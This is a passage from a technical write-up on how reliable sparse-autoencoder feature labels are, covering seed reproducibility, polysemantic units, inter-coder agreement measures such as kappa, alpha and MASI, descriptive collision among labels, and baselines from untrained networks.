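All these reruns used a fixed set of features. But an SAE starts training from random weights, and a different random seed can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a matched pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Only 42% of the features were shared for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

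Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers can do much better and should report consistency routinely. Their measure, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the average similarity of the best one-to-one pairing. For two SAEs with *n* features each and decoder directions a_i and b_j, it is

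$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i \cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

where M is any way of pairing each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other. The coefficient is 1 if the two SAEs contain the same directions in any order. It has no correction for chance, and random directions in Pythia's activation space would score between 0.1 and 0.2.

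| SAE design | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Song and colleagues selected the settings for each design by PW-MCC, so these are the best results from a range of settings. Many features could also lack a real counterpart even when the average is 0.82. For example, PW-MCC would be about 0.82 if 70% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest only 0.50.

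The two studies' results differ on which designs are most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found standard SAEs more consistent than TopK ones, the reverse of the order in the table. The studies used different models, SAE sizes and training settings. Song and colleagues' measure also counts features that never fire, which were common in their standard SAEs.

Both groups trained only a few SAEs per setting. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared, again with a threshold of 0.7. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Many reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

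The share of features that reappear when an SAE is retrained can depend heavily on how many features may fire on each token. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs at each of three settings on a small Pythia model. With 64 active features per token, 64% of the features in one SAE had a counterpart in both of the others. The figure was 56% with 128 active features and 3% with 256. Most features hardly ever fired at 256, but only about 16% of those that did were stable. All the SAEs saw the data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think probably made the features easier to match.

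### Agreeing on the units before labelling them

Interview coders have to agree on where passages begin and end before they can compare their codes. For feature labels, an SAE does this step by dividing a model's activations into the units to be labelled. Two training runs are like two coders dividing the same transcript.

Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that the two divisions often cover the same part of the activation space. The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they spanned much the same part of the space in every SAE. Similarly, two readers might agree on which pages of a transcript discuss money but divide those pages into different passages. Removing unstable features also did much less harm to the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

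A feature can have a high-scoring label and still not reappear in another SAE. One of Paulo and Belrose's features had a label about definite articles and other common words in legal language, with a detection score of 0.91. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.27 and a label about punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair to illustrate the point. On average, though, features that appeared in more SAEs had higher-scoring labels.

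When a feature in one SAE has a close counterpart in another, the two labels usually agree. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the features from two SAEs and rate how similar the paired labels were, from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for those below about 0.11. Each band had only 20 pairs, and the same model wrote and compared the labels, so other coders might agree less.

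Labels can also help predict whether a feature is stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy. Features that fire often are also more consistent. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average similarity between paired features rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common. A feature for a rare but dangerous behaviour could therefore be among the least reproducible.

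Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict which features are stable from a single SAE. The best predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a feature's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded features were the most stable, although the researchers had expected isolated ones to be. Given one stable and one unstable feature, a classifier that used crowding and five other statistics ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The test left out features that reappeared in only one of the other two SAEs, and those features are presumably harder to classify. Developers can also try to make training more consistent, as *Aligned Training* (2026) reports doing for two SAE designs.

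An auditor can keep the units fixed by giving every coder features from the same published SAE, as a content analyst might give everyone the same numbered passages. The resulting agreement applies to that SAE. To support a broader claim about the model, the auditor would have to train a second SAE, report what share of the first SAE's features have a counterpart in the second, and compare the labels of each matched pair. If 64% of features had a counterpart and the labels agreed for 60% of those pairs, only 38% of the original features would keep both their direction and their label.

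## Agreement on units that respond to several concepts

When a unit responds to more than one concept and the codebook allows only one label, two coders can study the same examples, write different labels and both be partly right. Kappa and alpha count such differences as ordinary unreliability. Kim and colleagues, who developed DECODE, thought polysemantic features might need their own category.

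### A neuron that fires on cats and cars

Suppose 60% of a neuron's activations are on texts about cats and 40% are on texts about cars. Giving this neuron a single label can go wrong in at least four ways.

Suppose 60% of a unit's activations are for cats and 40% are for cars. If each coder names one concept at random in those proportions, both will write "cats" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and "cars" 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so they will agree only 52% of the time, although neither has written anything false. If cats made up 90% of the activations, the coders would agree 82% of the time, mostly because both had left out the cars.

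Coders who see only a neuron's strongest examples may agree every time. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, but more strongly to cats, its 20 strongest examples could all be about cats. Every coder would then write "cats" and miss the cars. Barez and colleagues recommend having several people write explanations and measuring how well they agree, but the example Barez and colleagues give is a summary of a feature's highly activated samples, which carries this risk.

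Coders who do notice both concepts may look for a phrase that covers them, such as "things people own". They might agree on it, but it also covers phones and furniture, which don't activate the neuron.

The fourth problem arises when coders apply labels to new texts. Suppose coder A applies "cats" and coder B applies "cars" to 100 activating texts and 900 others that mention neither. Coder A accepts 60 texts, coder B accepts a different 40, and both reject the remaining 900. Raw agreement is 90%. Chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.04 + 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05. Both figures depend on how many irrelevant texts the researchers include, which is another form of the prevalence problem:

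| Activating texts | Other texts | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | −0.92 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | −0.32 |
| 100 | 900 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 99% | −0.005 |

Both labels would do fairly well in a detection test. With 100 activating texts and 100 non-activating ones, "cats" would correctly predict whether the unit fires for 80% of the texts and "cars" for 70%. Labels can therefore disagree more often than chance predicts even though each is a useful partial description of the unit.

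### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) described an early real case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied the final layer of BERT, an older language model, by running about 625,000 sentences through it from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of sentences from Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most strongly.

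On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, its top sentences described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. A coder who saw only one collection would have had a clear and confident answer about what the neuron responds to. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

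Two annotators examined each set of ten sentences and recorded whether it contained a pattern. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were a neuron's strongest examples, the strongest examples for a random direction in the activation space, or a random selection. The published counts are enough to calculate Scott's pi:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | Annotators disagreed | Raw agreement | Scott's pi |
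|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 20 | 3 | 2 | 92% | 0.70 |
| Random direction | 27 | 0 | 6 | 82% | −0.10 |
| Random sentences | 4 | 14 | 11 | 62% | 0.14 |

The annotators usually agreed that a neuron's sentences had a pattern, but the pattern often changed from one collection of sentences to another, and their agreement could not be used to detect this change. They disagreed most about the random sentences, where there was no unit to describe. They also had different thresholds for reporting a pattern, with one annotator reporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

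Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations for the illusion. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. Within a region, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there. The illusion was as common for random directions as for neurons, so a label that changes with the corpus doesn't prove that a unit encodes several concepts. The unit may respond to something else the coders haven't noticed, or to nothing they could name. Some directions did behave consistently, though. For just under 2% of the pairs of neurons and words tested, the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose in all four collections, far more than chance would produce.

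The practical advice was to test labels on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports a simple check of this kind. It studies neurons that each promote one next token, and the prompts that activated these neurons most strongly came from at least two parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

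A mixed corpus can also hide a rare concept. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) describes a neuron in GPT-2 small for which examples of the main behaviour outnumber those of a second behaviour by almost 50 to 1. Two coders who each picked one of these behaviours at random in those proportions would agree 96% of the time. A random sample of 20 activating examples would contain none of the rare ones about two times in three, and a sample would need about 150 examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

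### Scoring how polysemantic a unit is

Several automatic methods divide a unit's activating examples into groups and measure how different the groups are. Researchers have compared some of the resulting scores with human judgements.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives every unit five labels. PRISM selects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations and sorts them by meaning into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, then labels each cluster from its 20 strongest texts. The polysemanticity score is the average similarity between the five labels, so a low score indicates several concepts. The labels for a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as "possibly monosemantic" included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles such as "a".

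To test the labels, the researchers had a model write texts that fitted each label. They then scored how reliably the unit fired more strongly on those texts than on random ones, with 0.5 being the score expected by chance.

| Labels for GPT-2 XL neurons | Score |
|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's single label | 0.64 |
| Labels from other neurons, best of five | 0.65 |
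| Labels from other neurons, average of five | 0.52 |

The best of five unrelated labels did as well as OpenAI's single label, so part of PRISM's lead comes from having five attempts. PRISM's best labels are still much better than the unrelated ones. But the average of 0.65 suggests that many of its other labels are poor, which could inflate the polysemanticity score. A unit with one correct label and four mistaken ones would have five dissimilar labels and look highly polysemantic.

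Generic labels would cause the opposite error. If all five clusters were labelled "common words in context", any unit would look monosemantic. The researchers found that weaker language models tended to produce such labels. The fixed number of clusters also affects the score. If PRISM divided the cats-and-cars neuron into three cat clusters and two car clusters, six of the ten label pairs would combine a cat label with a car label. With four cat clusters and one car cluster, only four would, so the same neuron would appear less polysemantic.

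The human evidence for PRISM is slight. One co-author labelled the five clusters for each of six units without seeing the machine's labels, then rated how polysemantic each unit was on an 11-point scale. The paper reports a high correlation with the automatic scores but gives no coefficient. The rater received PRISM's own clusters, so nobody tested whether a person would have grouped the texts the same way.

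Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collected much more human data, on neurons in image classifiers. Their method converts each of a neuron's strongest image patches into a vector that represents its content, divides the vectors into two clusters, and adds up the vectors in each. If the sums are u and v, the polysemanticity measure is

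$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 0 when the two clusters point in the same direction and grows as their contents diverge.

Dreyer and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to look at a neuron's 20 strongest patches and say whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. Each task also included a control with a known answer, which showed patches either from one neuron with a clear theme or from two such neurons mixed together. The researchers dropped workers who got fewer than 72% of the controls right, which left 85 of 108 sets of answers. They report correlations above 0.74 between people's judgements and their measures of interpretability, including the one tested here.

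These correlations compare people with a formula. At least 11 workers remained for each set of neurons, so the same data could also be used to calculate an alpha for agreement among them. Dreyer and colleagues scored "one" as 0, "two" and "three or more" as 1, and "none" as 0.5, which hides some of the disagreement between workers. A neuron averages 0.5 both when every worker thinks its patches are random and when half see one theme and half see two.

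Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, add a correction for chance. They group the 50 strongest patches for each neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, into two to five clusters and calculate three scores:

- S, how well separated the clusters are
- Q, how closely the clusters correspond to the classes of the images
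- D, how much better each cluster matches its closest written concept than the next closest

They calculate each score again on randomised data, which gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and convert the real score to a value between 0 and 1. For S, this is

$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S-\mu)/\sigma}}$$

The index is the product of the three converted scores. A neuron at chance level on all three gets 0.5³, or 0.125.

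The index ranked real neurons from a late layer above randomised data 98.7% of the time. But a neuron that responds only to dog faces also differs from randomised data, so this result does not show that the index can distinguish polysemantic neurons from monosemantic ones. Dreyer and colleagues' mixed controls would be a more relevant test.

The chance correction for S also has a problem. Gupta and Kumar randomise the data by rotating all the patches' vectors together. A rotation leaves the distances between vectors unchanged, and the clusters depend only on those distances, so the rotated data should contain the same clusters as the original. This makes it hard to explain why S alone separated real neurons from randomised ones perfectly in the late layer.

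The rankings are not very stable either. When the researchers used 40 patches per neuron instead of 50, the new ranking had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the standard one. When they used a different model to match clusters to written concepts, the new D scores had a correlation of 0.21 with the originals.

Gupta and Kumar also edited images to test ten high-scoring neurons. Replacing the strongest patch with another from the same cluster raised the activation, while a patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. But a neuron that responds to both cats and cars should keep firing when a car replaces a cat, so the drop needs an explanation. Perhaps the new patch didn't fit its surroundings.

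### Odd-one-out tests

Researchers can look for a shared theme without asking anyone to name it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a test in which a person or model sees five short texts and has to pick out the intruder, the only one that doesn't activate a given feature. In the other four texts, marked tokens show where the feature fired, while tokens in the intruder are marked at random. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

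The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model and averaged 65%. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. On a set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87. The two presumably judged the same texts, because each feature had only three to five trials and luck would probably have kept the correlation much lower if the texts had been different.

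A feature with no visible theme will do badly on this test, but one with two themes may not. If the four activating texts came from the cats-and-cars neuron at random, a coder would see the following:

| Activating texts | Share of trials | Texts that look odd |
|---|---|---|
| All on one concept | 15.5% | the intruder |
| Three on one concept, one on the other | 49.9% | the intruder and one activating text |
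| Two on each concept | 34.6% | the intruder, next to two pairs |

A coder who guesses between the two odd texts in the 3–1 trials and picks the unpaired text in the 2–2 trials would be right 75% of the time, above the human average for the 56 features. Even a coder who guessed among all five texts in the 2–2 trials would score 47%. Paulo and Belrose also take all four activating texts from the same tenth of the activation range. If cats activate the neuron more strongly than cars, the texts in the top tenth might all be about cats, which would make the mixture even harder to detect.

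Coders' wrong answers are more informative than their scores. If coders keep choosing activating texts about cars as the intruder, the unit probably responds to cars as a second concept. Researchers lose this information if they record only whether each answer was correct.

A better test for several concepts would use five activating texts, four from one cluster and one from another. Paulo and Belrose ran a similar experiment with five activating texts, one of which activated the feature much more strongly or weakly than the others. When four of the strongest examples were mixed with a weak one, Llama 3.1 70B found the weak one 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose concluded that most features can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off.

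People should find the odd text nearly every time for the cats-and-cars neuron, but only about 20% of the time if the clusters are an arbitrary division of one concept. People could probably also separate kittens from adult cats, so a score above 20% shows only that the clusters differ. Running the same test on mixtures of two clean units, and on clusters from a single clean unit, would give the researchers baseline scores.

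### Labelling each cluster separately

The researchers can then treat each cluster as an item to code. Every coder gets the same clusters, shuffled with those from other units so that no coder knows which ones come from the same unit. Coders write one label per cluster, and matchers compare the labels as before. For the cats-and-cars neuron, two coders would probably agree on all the clusters, and the published label could then be "cats (60%), cars (40%)". A bootstrap for the coefficient should again resample whole units.

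The result depends on how the clustering program measures similarity. If a unit responds to plural nouns, a program that groups texts by overall meaning may split the texts that activate it into recipes, sports reports and legal documents. Coders would then see three topics where the unit responds to one grammatical pattern, the kind of mistake that Marks and colleagues' raters tended to make.

Foote's method reduces this risk by comparing texts according to what made the neuron fire. Let *h* be the vector that enters the neuron's layer and *w* the neuron's input weights. The method multiplies them entry by entry:

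$$e = h \odot w$$

The sum of the entries in *e* largely determines how strongly the neuron fires, so two texts have similar vectors if they activate the neuron through the same parts of its input. Across GPT-2 small, clustering on *e* instead of *h* alone reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and raised the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. Foote's evidence that these clusters contain fewer errors is anecdotal. Comparing how well coders agree on clusters from each method would help test this.

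The method also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. One neuron's examples formed six clusters, and two of them, both about numbers of events, were close together. Coders could use the hierarchy to decide whether two clusters are variations of one concept or separate concepts. But the number of clusters depends on a distance threshold, which Foote set at 0.5. Researchers should therefore repeat the coding with another threshold and report how much the labels change.

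### Sets of labels

Coders can also list every concept they see, as linguists have long done. In *Inter-annotator Agreement on a Multilingual Semantic Annotation Task* (2006), up to ten annotators matched each word in translated news articles to one or more concepts. They chose from an existing catalogue, so they didn't have to decide whether two differently worded concepts were the same. For feature labels, a matcher would have to decide that before agreement could be measured.

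Ordinary kappa and nominal alpha count {cats} and {cats, cars} as a complete disagreement. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, describes the choice that this forces on researchers: they can oversimplify their categories, or they can record distinctions that the usual coefficients measure badly. MASI is a distance between sets that gives credit for partial overlap. For sets A and B, it is

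$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \times M$$

The fraction, called the Jaccard index, is the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in either. M is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a concept the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. For {cats} and {cats, cars}, the Jaccard index is 1/2 and M is 2/3, so the distance is 1 − 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. For {cats} and {cars}, the distance is 1.

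MASI can replace the squared distance in the formula for alpha. Suppose two coders label four units:

| Unit | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {cats} | {cats, cars} |
| 2 | {dates} | {dates} |
| 3 | {legal terms} | {legal terms} |
| 4 | {colours} | {colours} |

The average distance within a unit is (2/3)/4 = 0.167. The eight sets form 28 possible pairs. Three pairs are identical, the pair from unit 1 has a distance of 2/3, and the other 24 have a distance of 1. The expected distance is therefore 24.67/28 = 0.881, and alpha is 1 − 0.167/0.881 = 0.81. Other distances give different results for the same labels:

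| Distance | {cats} against {cats, cars} | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 | 0.72 |
| MASI | 2/3 | 0.81 |
| 1 − Jaccard index | 1/2 | 0.86 |

The choice determines whether these labels reach the customary 0.80, so researchers should make it before they see the data. Passonneau adds that the level of agreement needed depends on how the data will be used. Coder A's omission of cars would matter a great deal to someone searching for every unit that responds to cars, but not to someone counting units that respond to animals.

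MASI also doesn't account for how often the unit fires on each concept. Leaving out cars has the same effect on the score whether they make up 40% of the activations or 2%. One could instead measure the share of activating examples that only one of the two sets covers. This would be 0.40 for {cats} against {cats, cars} on the imaginary neuron, but only about 0.02 for a similar omission on Foote's 50-to-1 neuron. However, MASI's equal treatment of concepts may be the better choice if the rare concept is dangerous.

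Listing more concepts doesn't automatically raise alpha. If both coders added "everyday objects" to every list, their sets would overlap more both within each unit and across different units, so the expected distance would fall along with the observed distance.

### Coding the number of concepts

A separate code for the number of concepts helps readers interpret the labels. Researchers could first ask whether the examples show any pattern, and then how many concepts they show (one, two, or three or more). Dreyer and colleagues placed "none" on the same scale as the other answers, which asking two questions avoids. Nominal alpha would suit the first question and ordinal alpha the second.

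The codebook needs a rule for what counts as two concepts, since cats and dogs could be two concepts or one ("pets"). Without such a rule, one of Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found nearly three times as many patterns per direction as another. Coders can use the unit's behaviour to decide, counting one concept if a single description fits both groups of examples without fitting many texts on which the unit doesn't fire. "Pets" would count as one concept for a unit that fires on cats, dogs and hamsters, but not for one that fires only on cats and dogs. To apply this rule, coders also need to see texts that don't activate the unit.

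Two coders can agree that a unit responds to two concepts but disagree about what the concepts are, so counting the concepts doesn't replace labeling them. The count is mainly useful for reporting agreement on units with one concept separately from agreement on the rest. Alpha could be 0.60 across all units but 0.80 for those with one concept and much lower for the others.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

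If polysemantic units cause coders to disagree, researchers might use disagreement to find them. This works only if the coders see examples of more than one concept and have to choose a single label. If two coders are allowed to list several concepts, they will both write "cats, cars" and agree.

Two coders are too few to show that the cats-and-cars neuron is polysemantic, because they would choose the same concept 52% of the time. Five coders would all agree only 9% of the time. But flagging every unit without a unanimous label would also flag many monosemantic units. Suppose each coder gives a stray label to 8% of monosemantic units. Then 34% of those units would get a stray label from at least one of five coders. If a fifth of all units resembled the cats-and-cars neuron and the rest were monosemantic, only about 40% of the flagged units would be polysemantic.

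A stricter rule would flag a unit as polysemantic only if it received two different labels, each from at least two coders. This would catch 58% of the polysemantic units and few of the others, provided that coders' stray labels rarely match. The rule could still wrongly flag a unit if coders shared a bias, or if two wrote "cats" and three wrote "animals".

Flagged units therefore need a second test. Researchers can draw new texts from the unit's whole activation range, add texts that don't activate it, and have at least two people who don't know which are which apply each label to all of them. Different causes of disagreement should leave different patterns:

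| Cause | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Several concepts | "cats" and "cars" | each label fits some activating texts and few others, and few texts fit both |
| Different levels of generality | "cats" and "animals" | nearly every text that fits the narrower label also fits the broader one |
| Vague wording | "homely things" | people disagree about which texts fit the same label |
| Coder error | "cats" and "weather" | one label fits activating texts no more often than other texts |

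For the cats-and-cars neuron, the two labels would have a kappa of −0.92 on the activating texts alone. If the labels were unrelated, about 24 of the 100 activating texts would fit both, but none does. A strongly negative kappa on the activating texts is good evidence that the unit responds to two concepts, provided that each label also predicts firing. The activations can also settle whether "cats" or "animals" is the more accurate label for a unit, by showing whether it fires on dogs and horses as well as cats.

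The causes can occur together. A unit might respond to cars and to several kinds of animal, and coders might describe the animals at different levels of detail. The people applying the labels may also share a misunderstanding. Researchers could use mixed controls like those in Dreyer and colleagues' study to measure how often the whole procedure succeeds. They could combine examples from two clean units, add single clean units for comparison, and count how many of each the procedure classifies correctly. Some mixtures should be uneven, because a procedure that detects every 50–50 mixture might still miss most units like Foote's.

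## Labels that coders agree on but that are wrong or too general

Coders may agree on a label for a unit with a single meaning even though the label is false or also fits many other units. Polysemantic units can also make coders disagree when none of them has made a mistake.

### One label for 101 features

Marks and colleagues published short expert labels for features in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted how often these features shared a label, which McCann calls descriptive collision. The 722 features had only 235 different labels, and 593 features (82%) shared their exact label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

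To measure how much a label narrows down the choice of feature, McCann uses bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates, so picking out one of N equally likely features takes log₂ N bits. If n_a features have label *a*, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n_a bits to find the right one. On average, the labels therefore provide

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

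Suppose there are eight features with four labels:

| Label | Features | Bits still missing | Share of features × missing bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| "dates" | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "legal terms" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "colours" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Identifying one of eight features takes 3 bits. The labels provide 1.75 bits on average, or 58%, leaving 1.25 missing. Identifying one of the 722 real features takes 9.50 bits, and the labels provide 6.65, or 70%. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of the missing 2.85 bits.

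McCann reports an average of 3.07 features per label, but more than half of the labels occur only once, which pulls the average down. The published counts imply that the label of a randomly chosen feature is given to at least 20 features on average.

Some of these shared labels are harmless. The 101 features labelled "plural nouns" come from 18 places in the two models, so anyone who knows a feature's place has far fewer candidates to consider. There would be five or six per place if the features were spread evenly. The ten features labelled "she" are a clearer problem because they all come from the same place.

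The bit count is also high for unique labels that mean nothing, such as serial numbers, which would provide all 9.50 bits. A shared label is more useful to a researcher who wants to find every feature that concerns plural nouns, but a researcher who claims that a model uses "the plural-noun feature" for some task has to say which of the 101 it is.

The exact percentages may not apply to other collections of labels. The 15 most common labels all concern grammatical number or the pronouns "he" and "she", so the features are not a random sample. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, since 470 Gemma features plus 277 Pythia features, minus one duplicate, is 746, not the 722 reported. On the other hand, McCann treated labels as the same only if their wording was identical, so "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" count as different labels.

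McCann expects machine-written labels to duplicate each other even more often but did not measure this. Identical wordings may be rarer among machine-written labels because they are often longer than the experts' labels, which averaged three words. A fair count would need a matcher that finds labels with the same meaning but different wording.

### Why agreement and detection scores miss collision

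If a second expert gave the 722 features the same labels as the first, including "plural nouns" for 101 of them, kappa and alpha would both be 1, and neither expert would have made a mistake. But the short labels leave out differences recorded in the experts' notes on some of these features, such as algebra, scientific writing or several languages.

The matching coefficient would not reveal the problem either, because it is 1 whenever all the same-unit pairs match, however many different units share a label. If the coders sometimes disagree, the coefficient does penalise general labels, but the penalty would be small in this collection because two different features drawn at random have the same label only about 3% of the time. Researchers should therefore publish the match rate for different-unit pairs separately and calculate it for features that fire on similar texts.

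A detection score can also be high for a label that fits many features. For example, one feature might fire on dog breeds in advertisements and another on dog breeds in veterinary reports, with both labeled "dog breeds". The scorer receives texts that activate the first feature, mixed with random texts. Few random texts mention dog breeds, so the label gets a nearly perfect score, and it does just as well for the second feature. McCann proves a narrower version of this point, that any detection-style score must be the same for two features that have the same label and fire on exactly the same test texts.

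McCann's proposed remedy, discrimination scoring, tests a label against the features most easily confused with its own. For feature *f*, the researcher finds the *k* other features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. For each neighbour *g*, the researcher draws pairs of texts, with *f* but not *g* firing on t_f, and *g* but not *f* firing on t_g. A language model acts as judge and uses the label of *f* to estimate J(t), the probability that text *t* activates *f*. The score is

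$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_g P\big(J(t_f) > J(t_g)\big)$$

For the two imaginary features, "dog breeds" fits both texts in every pair, so the judge can only guess and the score is about 0.5. The label "dog breeds in advertisements" would score close to 1. If a feature had eight neighbours and its label did not distinguish it from three of them, the score would be (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5)/8 = 0.81. These figures count a tie as half, but the published formula counts it as a failure, so the score would be 0 if the judge gave both texts the same probability.

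McCann has not run discrimination scoring at scale and reports no scores. The method takes 64 judgements per feature, with eight neighbours and four pairs per neighbour. McCann estimates that this is about 32 times as much work as a detection score, but a detection test can take 100 judgements, so the difference may be much smaller. The method also requires texts on which only one of the two features fires. If two features always fire together, only their positions in the network or their effects can distinguish them.

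A proposal that takes less work is to divide each label's detection score by the number of features that have the label. If about 105 features were labeled "plural nouns", a score of 0.95 would become 0.009. But an explainer could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural", and the adjusted score would depend on how many other features the researchers had happened to label.

### Good labels for untrained networks

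A label can be accurate without describing anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, while others had new random weights of about the same size as the trained ones. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word's usual representation.

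Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Fuzzing separated trained from random networks better on the smallest models.

Untrained networks can produce features with clear labels because each word still enters the network as the same vector every time. One feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on the word "trainers". Its three strongest examples were about staff at a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes. The machine-written label began with "Nouns denoting people who train others", which fits only the tennis club example. Two careful coders would probably have agreed on "the word 'trainers'" and been right, although the network had learned nothing about shoes or tennis.

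Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those features were more abstract. In the random models, features tended to fire on one or a few words at every depth. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores can fail to show such a difference, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

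A labelling study could include features from an untrained copy of the network as blind controls. Unlike random controls, these features often have a real pattern, so they show how much coders can agree when there are no learned concepts to describe.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some of the SAE's weights at or near their random starting values and trained the rest on activations from an intact language model, Gemma-2-2B. They scored 200 features from each SAE by having GPT-4o mini write a label for each feature from up to 15 texts, then use the label to classify 100 other texts, half of which activated the feature.

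| SAE | What stays random | Variance explained | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | nothing | 0.85 | 0.90 on average |
| Soft-frozen decoder | each feature's direction stays close to a random one | 0.79 | 0.88 on average |
| Frozen encoder | the weights that determine which texts activate a feature | 0.48 | above 0.7 for about 30% of features |

The soft-frozen SAE was not very random, which matters when interpreting the close match between the first two rows that the paper's summary emphasises. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a learned component of up to 0.6 at right angles to it. That is large in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder could also learn freely.

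A label usually describes when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline. Its features were much harder to label. The experiment is therefore better evidence that label scores provide little information about the decoder's directions than that random features get labels as good as those of learned features.

Because the true features of a real network are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, each made by combining a few of 3,200 invented directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

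### What happens when someone changes the unit

A label based on activating examples is a claim about what makes a unit fire. Developers often use it as a claim about what the unit does, but they can test that claim only by changing the unit and observing how the model's behavior changes.

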